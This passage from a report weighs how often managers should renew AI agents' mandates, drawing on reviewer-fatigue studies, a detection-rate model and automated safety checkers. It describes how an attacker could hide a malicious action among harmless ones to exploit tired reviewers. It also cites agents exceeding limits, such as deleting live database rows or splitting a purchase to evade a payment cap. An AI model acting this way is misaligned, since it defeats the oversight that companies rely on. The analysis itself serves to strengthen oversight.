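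People also tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they are looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew wide attention to this in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same weakness.

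Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that the main change when targets are rare is that people require more evidence before reporting one, not that they become worse at telling targets from other objects. Some misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, used an experiment with 60 people to link the misses to wandering attention.

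The more often a mandate is reviewed, the less likely each review is to find a new problem. If a deviation begins every 50 days on average, a new one will have begun since the previous review in 2% of daily reviews, 13% of weekly reviews and 45% of monthly reviews. A manager who renews the mandate every day will usually find nothing, and may come to expect nothing. More frequent renewal therefore increases both the risk that the manager grows careless from repeating the review so often and the risk that they grow careless because so few reviews turn anything up.

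The obvious remedies have a poor record in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Detection increased only with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but people then also reported more targets that weren't there. A manager could do something similar before each renewal by practising on ten old orders, half of them bad, but would then spend some time querying good orders.

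Finding a bad order in a purchasing record differs from spotting a knife in an X-ray image, partly because a manager can compare totals and ask colleagues. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence that detection rates fall when problems are rare than of how far they would fall for renewals.

### How much worse each review can get

The company can work out how much inattention would cancel the benefit of more frequent reviews. The basic cost model assumed that every review finds every deviation. Suppose instead that each review notices an ongoing deviation with probability d, the detection rate. On average, the first review comes T/2 days after the deviation begins. The manager needs 1/d reviews on average to notice it, so there are 1/d − 1 further intervals to wait after the first review. The average time to discovery is:

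T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If d is 1, this reduces to the T/2 of the basic model. The table compares weekly review with daily review at two lower detection rates:

| Renewal | Detection rate | Average time to discovery | Chance of discovery within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.6 | 8.2 days | 60% |
| Daily | 0.2 | 4.5 days | 79% |
| Daily | 0.1 | 9.5 days | 52% |

Daily review can therefore find deviations sooner than weekly review even if each daily review is only a third as likely to detect one. It becomes slower only if its detection rate falls below about 0.115, roughly a fifth of the weekly rate.

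The drop in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%, was a little over threefold. If weekly reviews caught 17% of deviations and daily ones 5%, daily review would still cut the average time to discovery from about 38 days to 19.5. The experiment's percentages come from single commands within one session, so they can't predict how a manager would behave over months. But they suggest that approval would have to become very reflexive before more frequent reviews delayed discovery.

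More frequent reviews can waste money well before that. For the buying agent, weekly renewal at a detection rate of 0.6 costs about $96 a day ($14 for reviews and $82 for deviations). Daily renewal at a rate of 0.2 costs $145, because reviews rise to $100 while losses from deviations fall by only $37. But careless reviews also take less of the manager's time, and if each one costs less than about $51, daily renewal becomes the cheaper option again.

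If the detection rate doesn't depend on the interval, imperfect reviews are a reason to renew more often. The best interval is then:

T = √(c / (rh(1/d − 1/2)))

With the buying agent's usual numbers and a constant detection rate of 0.6, this gives a renewal interval of 2.9 days, compared with 4.5 for perfect reviews. The best interval therefore depends on how quickly detection falls as renewals become more frequent, which nobody has measured for mandates.

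### Misses that repeat, and mistakes that happen once

In the formula, each review is an independent chance to notice the deviation. If a manager tends to miss the same order twice, the formula overstates the chance of catching it, as does the earlier arithmetic for several reviews within one undo window.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Repeating the same generic checks every day would not reveal those defects.

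People and software also tended to miss the same commands in Anthropic's study. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. A second reviewer who resembles the first would therefore probably add less than one whose mistakes were independent.

Suppose daily review has an average detection rate of 0.2, but half of the deviations are easy to notice (0.35) and half are hard (0.05). The average time to discovery is then about 11 days, not 4.5, because the hard cases take almost 20 days each. A similar split for weekly review, between 0.9 and 0.3, raises its average from 8.2 days to about 12, so daily review is only slightly faster. If the manager could never recognise some deviations, more reviews would not help find them.

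A different reviewer might be less likely to approve a renewal by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and not letting anyone who benefits from an agent's output oversee that agent. For example, someone from finance could review every third renewal, working from the invoices instead of the agent's own summary.

Average time to discovery is also the wrong measure for a single irreversible act. When the agent is about to email one supplier's confidential prices to another, a person has one chance to stop it. If a manager who sees only the riskiest messages would have a 60% chance of noticing this one, but a manager who has to approve every message would have a 10% chance, the extra prompts make the company less safe.

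*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem for 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, until reliability reaches 20%. When software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sent most routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success.

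These results follow from Turan's assumption about how people tire, and he calls for a study that measures it. Anthropic's testers got worse with repetition, as he assumed, but they started at 17% instead of 100%. A real company might therefore gain less from making fewer requests than his simulation implies.

Reid and colleagues recommend enforcing a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or find more reviewers. For renewals, this would mean limiting how many mandates one manager reviews in an afternoon, which matters most for companies that renew all their agents on the same day.

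### Calling a person only when something looks wrong

If software catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%, a company might reasonably question whether to keep interrupting people on a schedule. Some designers would have software monitor the agent continuously and alert a person only when it finds a problem.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company does this for single actions. The agent can do harmless things, such as reading files, without a check. A separate AI model checks riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve something. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do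 the job. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and brings in the user.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model, described earlier, also involves a person only when it detects a possible problem, but it assesses the whole run instead of single actions. When it pauses the work, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to the model. It deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

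For the buying agent, a checker of the first type could block an order from an unapproved supplier. A checker that follows the whole run might detect that the agent had split a $6,000 purchase into five smaller ones to stay under its $1,500 payment limit. Neither would normally need the manager's attention.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

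This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of the two methods. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flagged a larger share of harmless sessions in one mode. Nobody can work out the overall rate of harm without knowing how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

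The checkers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Whether a checker is the better choice therefore depends on whether the human reviewer still reads each request carefully.

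Asking people for approval less often may not make them more careful, either. In one of Yan's groups, software allowed eight harmless actions and asked participants about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than people who were asked about all 18 actions did. If fewer requests and a higher share of bad ones sharpened attention, this group should have done better. But the task took only about 11 minutes, so the people who saw every action had little time to tire.

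Another of Yan's groups first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they could allow the assistant to act, forbid it, or have it ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action and 46% in the group that had help from software. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers later and not at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. A company that fills a mandate with "ask the manager" similarly postpones its decisions to a time when the manager may be less inclined to refuse.

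The main objection to relying on checkers, as with logs and alarms, is that they compare the agent's conduct with its mandate but don't decide whether the mandate should continue. In most of the cases that auto mode missed, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. An outdated mandate is harder for a checker to catch, because the consent is real. A system that alerts people only when the agent breaks a rule may never alert anyone to an agent that keeps supplying a floor that has closed.

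Checkers can still reduce the need for frequent renewal. If they catch nine out of ten of the buying agent's deviations as soon as they begin, and each renewal review catches 60% of the rest, the best interval between renewals rises from 2.9 days to about nine. The manager would have about a third as many reviews to do, and could use them to consider whether the company still needs this agent and these limits.

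### Testing renewals directly

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring how often managers catch deviations when they renew mandates at different intervals. Several companies with similar buying agents could randomly assign managers to renew daily, weekly or monthly for six months. The researchers would plant test deviations in the purchasing records, as Reid and colleagues recommend for checking any system of human oversight. Finance staff would know which orders were fake and make sure no supplier received them.

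The researchers should plant three types of deviation: an obvious mistake, such as ten times too many gloves; an order that follows an outdated mandate, such as supplies for a closed floor; and a price that rises 1% a month. Each type should appear at the same monthly rate in every group. Daily reviewers would then find fewer problems per review than monthly reviewers, as they would in real life.

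For each planted deviation, the researchers would record how many days passed before someone noticed it and how many reviews missed it. If a manager who misses a deviation once is much less likely to notice it next time, the formula that treats reviews as independent is too optimistic. The researchers should also record false alarms and the time each review took. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which a company can do without an experiment.

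Two extra groups would help explain the results. One would renew daily but encounter planted deviations several times as often. If it noticed a much larger share of them than the ordinary daily group, the ordinary group probably missed deviations because they were rare. If it did no better, the number of reviews would be a more likely cause. The other group would renew daily with a form that requires managers to enter the limits afresh and justify one order, to test whether a better request can offset the effect of frequent requests.

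The experiment need not be very large. If weekly reviewers catch 60% of deviations at each review, daily reviewers will find them sooner only if they catch more than about 11.5% at each review. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a true rate of 20% from that threshold takes about 130 planted deviations in the daily group, so 65 managers with two each would be roughly enough. The researchers would need more if managers differed widely in how carefully they read.

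The hardest part would be keeping the managers' behaviour natural. The companies would have to tell them that test orders might appear, and people who expect a test check more carefully. Planting too many test orders would also make problems more common than they normally are. Planting only a few over six months would reduce both effects and give habits more time to form than they had in Anthropic's single sessions.
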